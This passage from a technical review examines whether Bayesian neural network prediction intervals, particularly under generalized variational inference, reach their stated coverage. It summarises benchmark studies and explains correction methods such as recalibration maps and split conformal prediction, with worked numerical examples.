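| Cold posterior, $T = 1/2$ | 9.09 | 8.67 to 9.51 |
| Likelihood squared | 9.52 | 9.10 to 9.95 |
| GVI, Rényi $\alpha = 2$ | 9.52 | 9.28 to 9.76 |

Cooling leaves the error in the mean unchanged and narrows the interval around it. Squaring the likelihood and setting $\alpha = 2$ both move the mean closer to the data, which can improve RMSE, but $\alpha = 2$ gives the narrowest interval of the four at the point where the prior introduces the most error.

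## Does observed coverage match the stated level out of sample?

No theorem determines the coverage of a GVI network, so researchers have to measure it by counting how many new observations fall inside the intervals. The main regression experiments on GVI reported error and likelihood instead. Researchers have measured coverage for standard VI and other closely related methods. When the test data resemble the training data, their 90% and 95% intervals often have coverage within about three percentage points of the stated level. On inputs unlike the training data, coverage can be far lower.

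### Coverage of a network, a method and an input

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, distinguish three kinds of coverage. Let $C_{\mathcal{D}}(x)$ be the interval that a network trained on data set $\mathcal{D}$ gives at input $x$.

| Coverage | Definition | Averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Of one trained network | $P(Y_* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(X_*) \mid \mathcal{D})$ | test cases |
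| Marginal | $P(Y_* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(X_*))$ | test cases and training sets |
| Conditional | $P(Y_* \in C_{\mathcal{D}}(X_*) \mid X_* = x)$ | training sets and outcomes at $x$ |

Most papers report the share of test cases covered by the intervals, which estimates the coverage of one trained network. This is the number a user who already has a network wants. Someone choosing a method for future use wants the marginal coverage. Anyone who acts on single cases needs the conditional coverage, because a good average can hide intervals that are too narrow at some inputs, as in the simulation by Sluijterman and colleagues.

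Coverage varies between training sets even if the model is right. In the one-weight example with a true weight of 0, the exact 95% prediction interval covers 95.9% of new observations if the ten training observations average 0, but 92.5% if they average 0.63, which is two standard errors from the true weight.

Coverage can vary much more between training sets when the model is a neural network. Staber and Da Veiga simulated 500 training sets for each of four regression problems and used networks with 2,651 to 20,501 parameters. On one problem, stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling had marginal coverage far below the 95% target, but coverage was close to 95% with some of the training sets. A researcher who had only one of those sets would have judged the method well calibrated. Because real data come as a single set, Staber and Da Veiga suggest the bootstrap, which imitates new training sets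 by drawing from the observed one with replacement.

### How far one test set can mislead

The Boston housing data have 506 rows, so a 10% test set has 51. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the observed coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{51}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated method then covers 47 or fewer of the 51 outcomes, which is 92% or less, about one time in four. A method with a true coverage of only 90% covers 48 or more, which is at least 94%, also about one time in four. One such test can't separate the two methods. Getting the standard error down to 1 point takes 475 test cases, and half a point takes 1,900.

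The usual benchmark repeats the split 50 times, which gives 2,550 checks of coverage on the Boston data. Because the test sets overlap and the data contain only 506 distinct observations, the standard error of the coverage estimate is closer to 1 percentage point, rather than the 0.4 points that independent checks would give.

Choosing settings adds another difficulty. Staber and Da Veiga ran most methods with ten step sizes (learning rates) and recorded the marginal coverage of 95% intervals and $Q^2$. A $Q^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than predicting the average outcome.

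| Method | Coverage closest to 95% | $Q^2$ at that setting | Coverage at the setting with the best $Q^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 0.99 | 88% |
| Langevin sampling | 97% | 0.93 | 71% |
| Langevin sampling with control variates | 94% | −1,000 | 66% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% rate | 83% | 0.98 | 83% |
| SWAG | 20% | 0.99 | 3% |

The Langevin sampler with control variates reached 94% coverage even though its predictions were far worse than a constant, so coverage is a poor guide on its own, without accuracy or interval width. Tuning for accuracy alone lowered the coverage of plain Langevin sampling to 71%. A Laplace approximation, which had no step size to tune, covered 99% with a $Q^2$ of 0.99, so its intervals were too wide.

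SWAG's 3% coverage also suggests that these intervals left out the noise variance. If they did, the coverage figures reflect only the spread of the network's output, and adding the noise would raise them all. With a $Q^2$ of 0.99, SWAG's predictions were accurate to within roughly the noise, so an interval that included it would have covered most outcomes.

Heek (2018), in *Well-Calibrated Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that VI and sampling methods gave well-calibrated networks only with settings tuned for a calibration test instead of accuracy. Published coverage therefore depends partly on what the researchers tuned for, and a favourable figure may not hold for a user who tunes for RMSE.

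### Why likelihood can rank methods wrongly

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with a long run of HMC, which they treated as the exact posterior. Their regression networks had one input, one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and standard normal priors. They gave every method the true noise level, started each 20 times and kept the run with the highest validation likelihood.

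In one problem the training data had a gap between −1 and 1. Probabilistic backpropagation, which updates a normal distribution for each weight one observation at a time, gave the same mean prediction as HMC but much less uncertainty in the gap. Its average log-likelihood on evenly spaced test points was −0.25, better than HMC's −0.42. The true function was close to the mean prediction in the gap, so narrow intervals scored well. No observations in the gap justified such narrow intervals, and a function that moved away from the mean prediction there would have reversed the ranking.

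Yao and colleagues then built a second problem in which the prior's uncertainty matched the variation in the data. The table shows eight of the methods, with 95% intervals and log-likelihoods converted to NLL.

| Method | NLL | RMSE | Observed coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1.40 | 0.85 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 1.27 | 1.18 | 86% | 2.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.65 | 0.90 | 84% | 1.50 |
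| DVI (black-box alpha) | 5.41 | 1.86 | 78% | 6.57 |
| Langevin sampling | 3.60 | 0.86 | 75% | 1.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.99 | 1.45 | 60% | 1.64 |
| Mean-field VI | 41.12 | 2.33 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 106.78 | 2.92 | 32% | 0.81 |

DVI has a better NLL than the deep ensemble, although the ensemble has half the RMSE, higher coverage and intervals less than a quarter as wide. Stochastic-gradient HMC has the best NLL of all, but its intervals are 46% wider than those of HMC for the same coverage. Confident misses raise NLL so much that a handful of test points can make one method score worse than another.

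Mean-field VI's intervals were nearly as wide as HMC's but covered only 46% of outcomes, compared with 86% for HMC. VI's low coverage here was mostly due to inaccurate predictions, since its RMSE was nearly three times HMC's. From the coverage alone, a reader might wrongly conclude that VI's intervals were half as wide as they should be.

HMC itself falls nine points short of 95%. The test included regions with few training observations, where most of the methods understated the uncertainty.

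Yao and colleagues warn that coverage also does not reliably show how well a method approximates the exact posterior, because even a good approximation can have poor coverage if the model is bad. This matters less for GVI with a Rényi divergence, which does not aim at the exact posterior.

### How closely the tested networks resemble GVI

Coverage results are more relevant to GVI when the training objective is more similar to GVI's. The objectives researchers have tested differ in which of GVI's three choices they change.

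| Training objective | Within GVI? | What its coverage can show |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss plus a Rényi divergence | yes | how the best-known form of GVI performs |
| Usual loss plus a Jensen-Shannon divergence | yes | the effect of a bounded divergence |
| Another loss plus a weighted KL divergence | yes | the effect of the loss, the weight and the family |
| Usual loss plus KL (standard VI) | yes | the baseline that GVI is meant to improve |
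| DVI | no | the effect of a wider weight posterior |
| Dropout, ensembles and sampling | only through special constructions | a comparison |

The best evidence on DVI's measured coverage comes from the comparison by Yao and colleagues. DVI's intervals had 78% coverage and mean-field VI's had 46%, but DVI's average width was 6.57 ± 12.74, so some runs had very wide intervals. The comparison also fixed the noise at its true level, which ruled out the tiny learned noise variances of the original GVI experiment, so the 78% applies to problems with a known noise level.

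In *Reliable Uncertainties for Bayesian Neural Networks using Alpha-divergences*, Hortúa, Malagò and Volpi (2020) compared training a network with an alpha-divergence to applying the divergence in a calibration step after training, using regression problems. The calibration step gave better calibrated uncertainty for some values of $\alpha$ and was more efficient for complex networks. This counts against relying on the training divergence to set the interval width, although their alpha-divergence measures distance to the posterior, as in DVI, rather than departure from the prior.

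Thiagarajan and Ghosh (2022), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence Based Novel Loss Functions for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the KL divergence from the prior with versions of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so their objective does belong to GVI. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions with a mixture of both, and one of their versions is bounded. They reported better results than with KL on noisy CIFAR-10 images and on a biased set of breast-tissue images. Both are classification tasks, which produce no prediction intervals for a continuous outcome.

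In the one-weight example, a bounded divergence narrows the credible interval much more than the prediction interval. The ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however narrow the posterior becomes. With ten observations averaging 0, minimizing the loss plus this divergence gives a 95% credible interval of about ±0.27, compared with ±0.59 for standard Bayes. This narrower interval contains only about 62% of the exact posterior's probability, but the 95% prediction interval still contains about 94% of the exact predictive distribution.

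### Standard VI on test data like the training data

Hosseini and Karimi (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Nonlinear Regression*, compared the coverage of mean-field VI at six levels with that of HMC and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that sets its trajectory lengths automatically. Their first experiment simulated 1,000 observations with five inputs and normal noise, and repeated this 50 times. The second used the UCI energy data, which relate a building's design to its heating demand, with 30 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. The networks in both experiments had two hidden layers of 20 units.

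| Data and method | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | Average width at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, NUTS | 50 | 71 | 80 | 91 | 95 | 0.497 |
| Simulated, VI | 49 | 68 | 78 | 88 | 93 | 0.452 |
| Energy, NUTS | 50 | 71 | 80 | 91 | 95 | 7.04 |
| Energy, VI | 49 | 68 | 78 | 87 | 92 | 6.11 |

VI undercovers by one to three percentage points, and the gap tends to grow with the stated level. On the simulated data, its 95% intervals are 9% narrower than those of NUTS. Narrowing a calibrated normal interval by 9% lowers its coverage to 92.5%, so the difference in width explains the shortfall. VI was faster, taking 96 seconds to NUTS's 813.

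The energy results deserve less weight because the published widths and errors are hard to reconcile. NUTS has a mean squared error of 1.22. If its errors were normal, 95% intervals would be about 4.3 wide, but the reported average width is 7.04. If every building's interval were that wide, the coverage in the table would imply a mean squared error of at least 2.2. The figures are consistent only if the widths vary greatly between buildings and the network makes its largest errors where its intervals are narrow.

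Hosseini and Karimi also simulated data whose noise grows away from the centre, and had the network predict the noise level at each input. The ordinary network's intervals covered 95% with an average width of 1.334, and the VI network's covered 97% with an average width of 1.338. They describe the VI network as closer to the nominal level, but in their results the ordinary network was closer. The learned noise was enough here, and uncertainty about the weights added almost nothing to the width.

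Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) obtained different results in a chemistry study, *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained networks to predict the energies of atomic structures, which takes less computation than quantum-mechanical calculations. They compared an ensemble of five networks with mean-field VI and with a radial BNN, the VI variant also used in the retinopathy study. The data were 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, including 781 in the test set. They trained each method on the full training data and again on 20% of it.

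The calibration error is the root mean square gap between observed and nominal coverage over all levels, so 0.10 means a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Sharpness is the average predicted standard deviation. Both sharpness and the RMSE are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

| Training data | Method | Calibration error | Sharpness | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Mean-field VI | 0.13 | 41 | 39 |
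| All | Radial BNN | 0.06 | 21 | 38 |
| All | Deep ensemble | 0.10 | 11 | 9 |
| 20% | Mean-field VI | 0.27 | 115 | 259 |
| 20% | Radial BNN | 0.05 | 45 | 466 |
| 20% | Deep ensemble | 0.20 | 46 | 291 |

The ensemble has by far the narrowest predictions on the full data, with comparable calibration. The radial BNN has the lowest calibration error both on the full data and with 20% of it, but with 20% its predicted standard deviation is a tenth of its RMSE, and its NLL is 58, against −3.3 for the ensemble. A small share of the structures must have had errors many times larger than predicted. A coverage curve counts these the same as outcomes just outside the interval, so coverage can look excellent even when the worst errors are dangerous.

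The networks also predicted the force on each atom, but these predictions were poorly calibrated. With the full data, the calibration error was 0.51 for mean-field VI, 0.45 for the radial BNN and 0.26 for the ensemble. Intervals that contained no observations would score about 0.58. On a second data set of 7,165 small organic molecules, where the networks predicted only energies, mean-field VI and the ensemble had almost the same calibration error, 0.15 and 0.14. The radial BNN, the best calibrated on titanium dioxide, was the worst on the molecules, at 0.25.

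Farris and colleagues chose the noise variance, the width of the prior and the starting width of the posterior by an automated search on validation data. The calibration of mean-field VI also varied considerably across five training runs from different random starts, at 0.13 ± 0.08 on the full titanium dioxide data. A single trained network could therefore be well or badly calibrated by chance.

### Forecasts of later periods

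Random splits put training and test cases side by side in time. Forecasts are a harder test, because conditions may have changed.

Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026), in *Beyond Car Sharing*, predicted how much computing power the cars near a mobile-phone base station could lend one second later. They derived this from a week of GPS records from Beijing taxis, assuming a fixed capacity for each car. For each of 45 stations, they trained a Bayesian neural network with variational inference on four days of data, validated it on the fifth and tested it on the sixth.

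| Method | Median coverage of 95% intervals | Median width | Average gap over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational BNN | 95.7% | 287 | 13.2 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0% | 1,006 | 19.8 points |
| Deep ensemble | 98.1% | 313 | 18.0 points |

Widths are in trillions of operations per second. At the 95% level, the BNN's coverage is nearly exact at 95.7% and its intervals are the narrowest, while dropout and the ensemble cover too much. But Lobato and colleagues measured that coverage after rescaling the BNN's predictive spread on the validation day to fit the 95% level. The last column averages the gaps between observed and stated coverage at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and shows that the correction did not carry over to the other levels.

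A single rescaling factor also failed to fit every station, which the average over stations hides. Observed coverage fell up to 17 points below the nominal level at the quiet stations, where the predictions were overconfident, and rose up to 24 points above the nominal level at the stations with the most variable traffic.

At the most variable stations, the spread in coverage of the 95% intervals between stations and repeated runs fell from 14.3 percentage points with 25 weight draws per interval to 1.9 with 1,000. Some reported miscalibration may therefore come from using too few draws, which can be fixed with more computing time.

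Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the closest of these tests to GVI, in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*. They first trained encoders, networks that turn a stretch of a time series into a compact description. Each encoder minimized an expected reconstruction loss, in some cases with a term that compares different windows, plus a weighted KL divergence from the prior. That is a GVI objective, although they don't use the name. The weights were low-rank products of two random matrices, as in the singular BNNs of Toure and Stephens.

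They then added a small Bayesian network that forecasts the next 96 time steps and predicts its own noise level. They trained it on seven new data sets covering weather, electricity use, transformer temperature, muscle signals and industrial machinery. The network's loss, β-NLL, is a modified NLL that gives more weight to observations with high predicted noise than the usual NLL does. It is unrelated to the robust beta loss of Knoblauch and colleagues. The table gives results for nominal 90% intervals, averaged over the seven data sets and three training runs.

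| Method | Observed coverage | Average width | Mean distance from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured (low-rank) BNN | 90.5% | 1.77 | 3.2 points |
| Full-rank Bayes by Backprop | 92.3% | 2.10 | 3.3 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.8% | 1.65 | 4.9 points |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 1.52 | 6.1 points |
| Network with fixed weights | 82.6% | 1.48 | not reported |

The last column averages each data set's distance from 90%, so overcoverage on one set can't cancel undercoverage on another. The structured BNN and full-rank Bayes by Backprop are nearly tied on this measure, but the structured BNN's intervals are 16% narrower. Both Bayesian networks come closer to 90% than dropout and the ensemble, but their intervals are wider. Toure and colleagues chose the rank and the weight on the KL divergence partly by calibration on validation data, which may have helped the structured BNN.

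Coverage differs widely between data sets, despite the average of 90.5%. In the separate results published for a version with three encoders instead of four, coverage ranged from 79.4% on transformer temperature to 97.3% on machine vibration, with an average of 89.0%. Checking only one level can also be misleading. On the muscle signals, coverage of the 90% intervals was 92.1%, but the average gap between observed and stated coverage over the levels from 10% to 90% was 20.6 points.

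Most of the coverage in these experiments came from the learned noise. In an earlier version, the forecasting network did not predict a noise level, so the intervals included only the spread from the weights. Dropout then covered 32.8% of outcomes and the ensemble 24.6%, compared with 87.8% and 84.6% in the final version. The structured BNN covered 80.6% even without the noise, which shows that its weight posterior was much wider. A network with fixed weights and learned noise covered 82.6%, so a method can come within eight points of the target without Bayesian inference.

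Coverage can also change with the forecast horizon. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (Morris, 2024) used BNNs to forecast flu-like illness in the United States over four seasons. In the most accurate network, the uncertainty from the weights did not grow with the horizon as it should, and Morris changed the sampling procedure to correct this. Four seasons also provide few independent checks on coverage, because most weekly forecasts in an unusual season can miss together. A standard error that treats weeks as independent is therefore far too small.

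### Inputs unlike the training data

The clearest failures appear where the test inputs lie outside the range of the training data. In a second simulated problem, Staber and Da Veiga trained on 100 observations of the curve $0.1x^2$ and tested at 200 inputs, some of them outside the training range. Deep ensembles and several Langevin and stochastic-gradient HMC samplers predicted accurately but had difficulty reaching 95% coverage. Their intervals did not widen enough as the inputs moved away from the data. Staber and Da Veiga did not test mean-field VI.

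*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* tests common uncertainty estimation methods, none of them GVI, on eight image-based regression problems. The methods were well calibrated when training and test images came from the same source, but all of them became highly overconfident on many of the shifted data sets. Good coverage on a random split therefore doesn't show that coverage will hold under distribution shift.

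Toure and colleagues also measured coverage on unfamiliar data by using their Bayesian encoders, without retraining, to reconstruct the seven new data sets. The nominal 90% intervals included only the spread from the weights. Coverage was between 72% and 89% on the encoders' own training data, depending on the source. On the new data, it averaged 63% for the three encoders that were least uncertain relative to their own training data, and 29% for four encoders picked at random. The comparison is rough because the encoders and measurements differ, but coverage clearly fell.

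Uncertainty can respond to a shift in the data and still be too small. Toure and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread of an encoder's output on other data sets to its spread on its own training data. For an encoder trained on the torque of a turbine shaft, the ratio generally rose with the distance between the data sets, and reached 1,878 on electricity use. For an encoder trained on sound recordings, the ratio levelled off at about 3. It fell below 1 on the torque data and a set of human movements, meaning that this encoder was more certain on those data sets than on its own training data.

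The choice of $\alpha$ in GVI should also have its largest effect at shifted inputs. Suppose the one-weight network is $f_w(x) = wx$ and was trained on ten observations at $x = 1$ whose outcomes average 0. The table gives the 95% prediction interval at three inputs and the share of new outcomes it contains if the prior and likelihood are correct.

| Input | Rényi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Standard Bayes | Rényi, $\alpha = 2$ |
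|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ (in the data) | ±2.10, 95.6% | ±2.05, 95.0% | ±2.01, 94.5% |
| $x = 5$ | ±4.25, 98.1% | ±3.55, 95.0% | ±2.92, 89.3% |
| $x = 10$ | ±7.80, 98.6% | ±6.23, 95.0% | ±4.75, 86.5% |

The coverages differ by 12 points at $x = 10$ but by only about one point at the training input, because the output spread grows with the input and the noise does not. The original experiment used random splits, so it could not show this. Measuring coverage at inputs away from the training data would be a much stricter test of whether its narrower posteriors, at $\alpha$ above 1, were too narrow.

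## Can the intervals be corrected?

The intervals can be corrected to reach their stated coverage on average over new cases that resemble the held-out data used for the correction. A user can tune one setting of the network, relabel the intervals' stated levels, or rescale the intervals by conformal prediction. Conformal prediction guarantees this average coverage in finite samples, but no correction can ensure the stated coverage at every input.

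### Tuning one setting

The least intrusive correction is to choose $\alpha$, the temperature $T$ or the noise variance $\sigma^2$ on held-out data. The user tries several values, measures coverage or a proper score such as NLL on that data, and keeps the best value.

The choice of setting matters because $\alpha$ and $T$ change only the spread of the network's output. Suppose that in the one-weight example the model assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 1.5. The true weight is 0 and the ten observations average 0. The standard 95% prediction interval of ±2.05 then covers 83% of new outcomes. Lowering $\alpha$ towards 0 widens the interval only to ±2.21, which covers 86%, so no positive $\alpha$ reaches 95%. Correcting the assumed noise level widens it to ±3.06, which covers 96%.

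Rescaling the predictive variance also takes less work than changing $\alpha$, which requires a new fit for each value. If the network predicts a normal distribution with mean $m_i$ and variance $v_i$ for held-out case $i$, the factor $c$ that gives the best NLL when it multiplies every variance is

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(y_i-m_i)^2}{v_i}.$$

If the squared errors average 1.7 times the predicted variances, every interval becomes 30% wider.

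Scaling by a single factor changes the width of the predictive distribution but not its shape. Suppose the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. If the user scales a normal prediction until its 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes, its 50% intervals cover 65% and its 99% intervals cover 97.5%. Lobato and colleagues had this problem with their traffic forecasts, where a factor fitted at 95% left large coverage errors at other levels.

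Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, tunes a single spread parameter for a network without a weight posterior. The Bayesian bootstrap gives the training observations random weights and measures how the predictions change. Retraining the network for every set of observation weights would take too long, so Gibson approximates each retrained network by one step from the original, using the gradients and curvature of the loss. The spread parameter is a concentration that controls how unequal the observation weights are, and more unequal weights give wider intervals. Gibson chooses it on held-out data, using either coverage or the log score (NLL with its sign reversed).

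On ten standard test functions, Gibson compared the tuned bootstrap with a BNN fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The nominal 90% intervals of both methods had 86% coverage on average. Gibson's text gives the BNN's coverage as around 55%, but in the published results it ranges from 75% to 92.5% across the ten functions. Coverage on individual functions differed from 90% by an average of 9 percentage points for the bootstrap and 4.5 for the BNN. The bootstrap had the better average log score, but the BNN had the better score on seven of the ten functions.

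On the California housing data, the bootstrap's 95% intervals covered 89.1% of prices, and Monte Carlo dropout's covered 94.7%. Choosing the parameter by log score gives no conformal guarantee, despite the method's name.

### Mapping stated levels to observed levels

A map from stated to observed levels can correct every level separately. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, build one in three steps:

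1. For each held-out case, compute $p_i = F_i(y_i)$, the probability that the network gave to outcomes no larger than the observed one.
2. For each level $p$, let $R(p)$ be the share of cases with $p_i \le p$, and fit an increasing curve through these shares.
3. Replace each predictive distribution $F$ by $R(F)$.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95% quantile, the map relabels that point as the 80% quantile. The corrected 90% interval runs from the point where $R(F) = 0.05$ to the point where $R(F) = 0.95$. In the Student t example, such a map would correct the 50% and 99% intervals as well as the 95% ones.

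Kuleshov and colleagues tested the map on eight UCI data sets, with a dropout network as the approximate BNN. They measured calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between stated and observed levels. The map reduced this error on all eight, from an average of 0.125 to 0.030, while a deep ensemble without the map averaged 0.126. With Bayesian linear regression, the map slightly increased the error on two of the eight.

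They fitted the map on the training data and saw no significant overfitting, but if a network does overfit, this approach makes the corrected intervals too narrow. Another weakness, according to *Quantile Regularization* (2020), is that the shares $R(p)$ already increase with $p$, so fitting an increasing curve does not smooth them.

A good calibration curve after this correction is also weak evidence that the network gives wider intervals where its errors are larger. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) applied the correction to random uncertainty estimates, unrelated to the real errors, and the result was almost perfectly calibrated. This can happen because the correction adjusts coverage averaged over all cases, and intervals with random widths can have the right average coverage.

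Another version of the method maps the predicted variance of each case to its typical squared error, using an increasing step function that assigns the same value to many cases. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) shows, on 13,885 predicted molecular energies, that these ties make the ranking of cases by uncertainty ambiguous, which distorts calibration statistics that group cases by rank.

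In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) compared corrections on 57 data sets, using networks without weight posteriors. They kept 15% of each data set for the correction. Recalibration maps and conformal methods gave better calibration than penalties added to the training loss, but for most models they gave a worse continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the whole predictive distribution lies from the outcome. Combining a training penalty with a later correction did not significantly improve calibration, and it made the scores worse.

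Dheur and Ben Taieb also proved that the map is a form of conformal prediction if the share $R(p)$ has $n+1$ instead of $n$ in its denominator, which gives it the same guarantee for intervals with no lower limit. The guarantee requires new data to be like the old data, and *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) states the same condition for applying an estimated map to new forecasts.

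A Madrid master's thesis, *Técnicas expresivas de calibración para clasificadores multiclase* (Álvarez Balanya, 2020), uses GVI to train a small BNN that turns an ordinary image classifier's raw class scores into better calibrated class probabilities. The BNN has a mean-field normal posterior and a standard normal prior, and its training objective uses the Rényi divergence. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, and the images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs.

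Earlier work with standard VI limited the number of weight draws at prediction time, because using few draws makes the predictions more uncertain. The best number had to be chosen using validation data. Álvarez Balanya expected the Rényi divergence to give a suitable spread without this limit, and reported promising results that depended less on the training settings than results from standard VI. The thesis concerns class probabilities, so its results are not evidence about intervals for a continuous outcome.

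### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction leaves the network as it is and uses held-out errors to decide how wide the intervals should be. With a GVI network, 99 held-out observations and a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. Set aside the 99 observations and train the network on the rest.
2. For each held-out observation, compute the scaled error
$$e_i = \frac{|y_i - m(x_i)|}{s(x_i)}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(f_w(x)\big) + \sigma^2},$$
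where $m(x)$ is the average output over the weight draws.
3. Sort the 99 scaled errors and call the 90th smallest $\hat e$.
4. For a new input $x_*$, report the interval $m(x_*) \pm \hat e\, s(x_*)$.

If the predictive distributions were normal and calibrated, $\hat e$ would be about 1.64. Suppose it is 2.1, which means that the original intervals were too narrow. With noise of 0.4, the correction has this effect at three inputs:

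| Output spread | $s(x)$ | Original 90% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | ±0.68 | ±0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | ±0.82 | ±1.05 |
| 1.2 | 1.26 | ±2.08 | ±2.66 |

GVI supplies $s(x)$, so the corrected intervals are still wider where different draws of the weights give more varied outputs. The choice of $\alpha$ still matters after the correction because a larger $\alpha$ shrinks this spread and makes the widths more similar across inputs. The value of $\hat e$ then sets their overall level.

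The proof of coverage requires the 99 held-out observations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The network is already fixed, so the 100 scaled errors are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new outcome lies inside the interval exactly when its error is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. This happens when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

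For a 90% interval, the method takes the $k$-th smallest of $n$ held-out errors, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up, and the coverage is $k/(n+1)$. This requires at least 9 held-out observations, and a 95% interval requires at least 19. The correction also works at other levels, each with its own $k$. With $n = 99$, for example, a 50% interval uses the 50th smallest error.

The proof uses no property of the prior, the loss, the divergence or the variational family, so the guarantee also holds for a badly fitted network, although its intervals will be wide.

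The 90% coverage is an average over both held-out sets and new cases. With 99 held-out cases, the actual coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 999, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Using the same data to choose $\alpha$ and set $\hat e$ weakens the guarantee. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023) describes how to avoid this with two held-out sets. The user would fit GVI at several values of $\alpha$, compare the corrected intervals on the first set, and compute the final $\hat e$ for the chosen network on the second.

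As an alternative to scaled errors, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends basing the conformal score on the posterior predictive density for Bayesian models. The corrected set then contains every outcome whose density exceeds a threshold chosen on held-out data. The set can be lopsided if the predictive distribution is skewed, or split in two if the distribution has two peaks. Under certain assumptions, including a correct model, these sets have the smallest average size of any conformal sets with the same coverage.

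### Coverage and width before and after

In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) applied conformal correction to several methods on ten data sets, using 50 random splits and a target coverage of 90%. They left out full BNNs because there are many possible priors and approximations, but included dropout, ensembles and a Gaussian process fitted by variational inference. They trained the uncorrected methods on all the training data and the corrected ones on half of it. The table gives results for power-plant output and for pupils' results in a Tennessee class-size study, with interval widths in standard deviations of the outcome.

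| Method | Power plant, coverage | Power plant, width | Schools, coverage | Schools, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, output spread only | 35.2% → 90.1% | 0.20 → 0.76 | 30.9% → 90.5% | 0.75 → 3.10 |
| Dropout with learned noise | 93.9% → 90.1% | 0.83 → 0.74 | 88.4% → 90.4% | 2.87 → 3.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.0% → 90.0% | 0.82 → 0.73 | 90.1% → 90.2% | 2.96 → 3.03 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 92.3% → 90.1% | 0.80 → 0.75 | 90.6% → 90.4% | 3.01 → 3.01 |

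In dropout's first row, which leaves out the noise, the intervals missed most outcomes, and conformal prediction made them about four times as wide. On the power-plant data, the other three methods' intervals were too wide, and conformal prediction narrowed them by 6% to 11%.

On the school data, all four methods ended with the right coverage, but their intervals were nearly useless. A single interval used for everyone would need a width of about 3.24 to reach that coverage, and the networks' intervals were only 4% to 7% narrower.

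*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) tested a network closer to a BNN, an image classifier whose last layer had a normal prior and a variational posterior. The classifier's prediction sets, which list the plausible diagnoses for a skin photograph, missed the target coverage until a conformal step corrected them. Because these are sets of classes, the result supports conformal correction but does not show how wide regression intervals should be.

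### Where the guarantee stops

Calibration needs held-out data, and halving the training set to provide it can make the network less accurate. On simulated robot-arm data with 8,192 rows, the deep ensemble's $R^2$, the share of variance explained, fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Its intervals widened from 1.03 to 1.62, while coverage fell from 95% to 90%. When Dewolf and colleagues kept a quarter of the data for calibration instead of half, widths fell by 7% on average and coverage hardly changed. Reusing the training data for calibration made coverage drop sharply for some models.

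Leave-one-out methods avoid the split by predicting each observation from all the others. The *conformalbayes* software (McCartan, 2025) does this for Bayesian models without refitting, by reweighting the existing posterior draws. The reweighting divides out one observation's likelihood, which, as explained earlier, is not exact for GVI with a Rényi divergence. In the one-weight example at $\alpha = 0.5$, removing one of the ten observations this way gives a posterior variance of 0.174, while refitting to the other nine gives 0.161.

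Time series are often not exchangeable. If conditions change after calibration, the old errors are a poor guide to the new ones. For example, if the errors are normal and their standard deviation doubles while the predicted widths stay the same, the corrected 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes. Dewolf and colleagues treated all their data as static for this reason.

**The guarantee is an average over inputs.** Mhalla (2025) notes in *Conformal Prediction* that coverage at every input is generally impossible to guarantee without assumptions about the data. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in 80% of cases and 3 in the other 20%. If the network predicts perfectly and every case gets the same width, the corrected 90% interval is ±2.37. It covers 98% of the quiet cases and 57% of the noisy ones, which averages to 90%. Dividing by the right $s(x)$ would give 90% in both groups,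 but the guarantee holds whether or not $s(x)$ is right, so it cannot be used to check $s(x)$.

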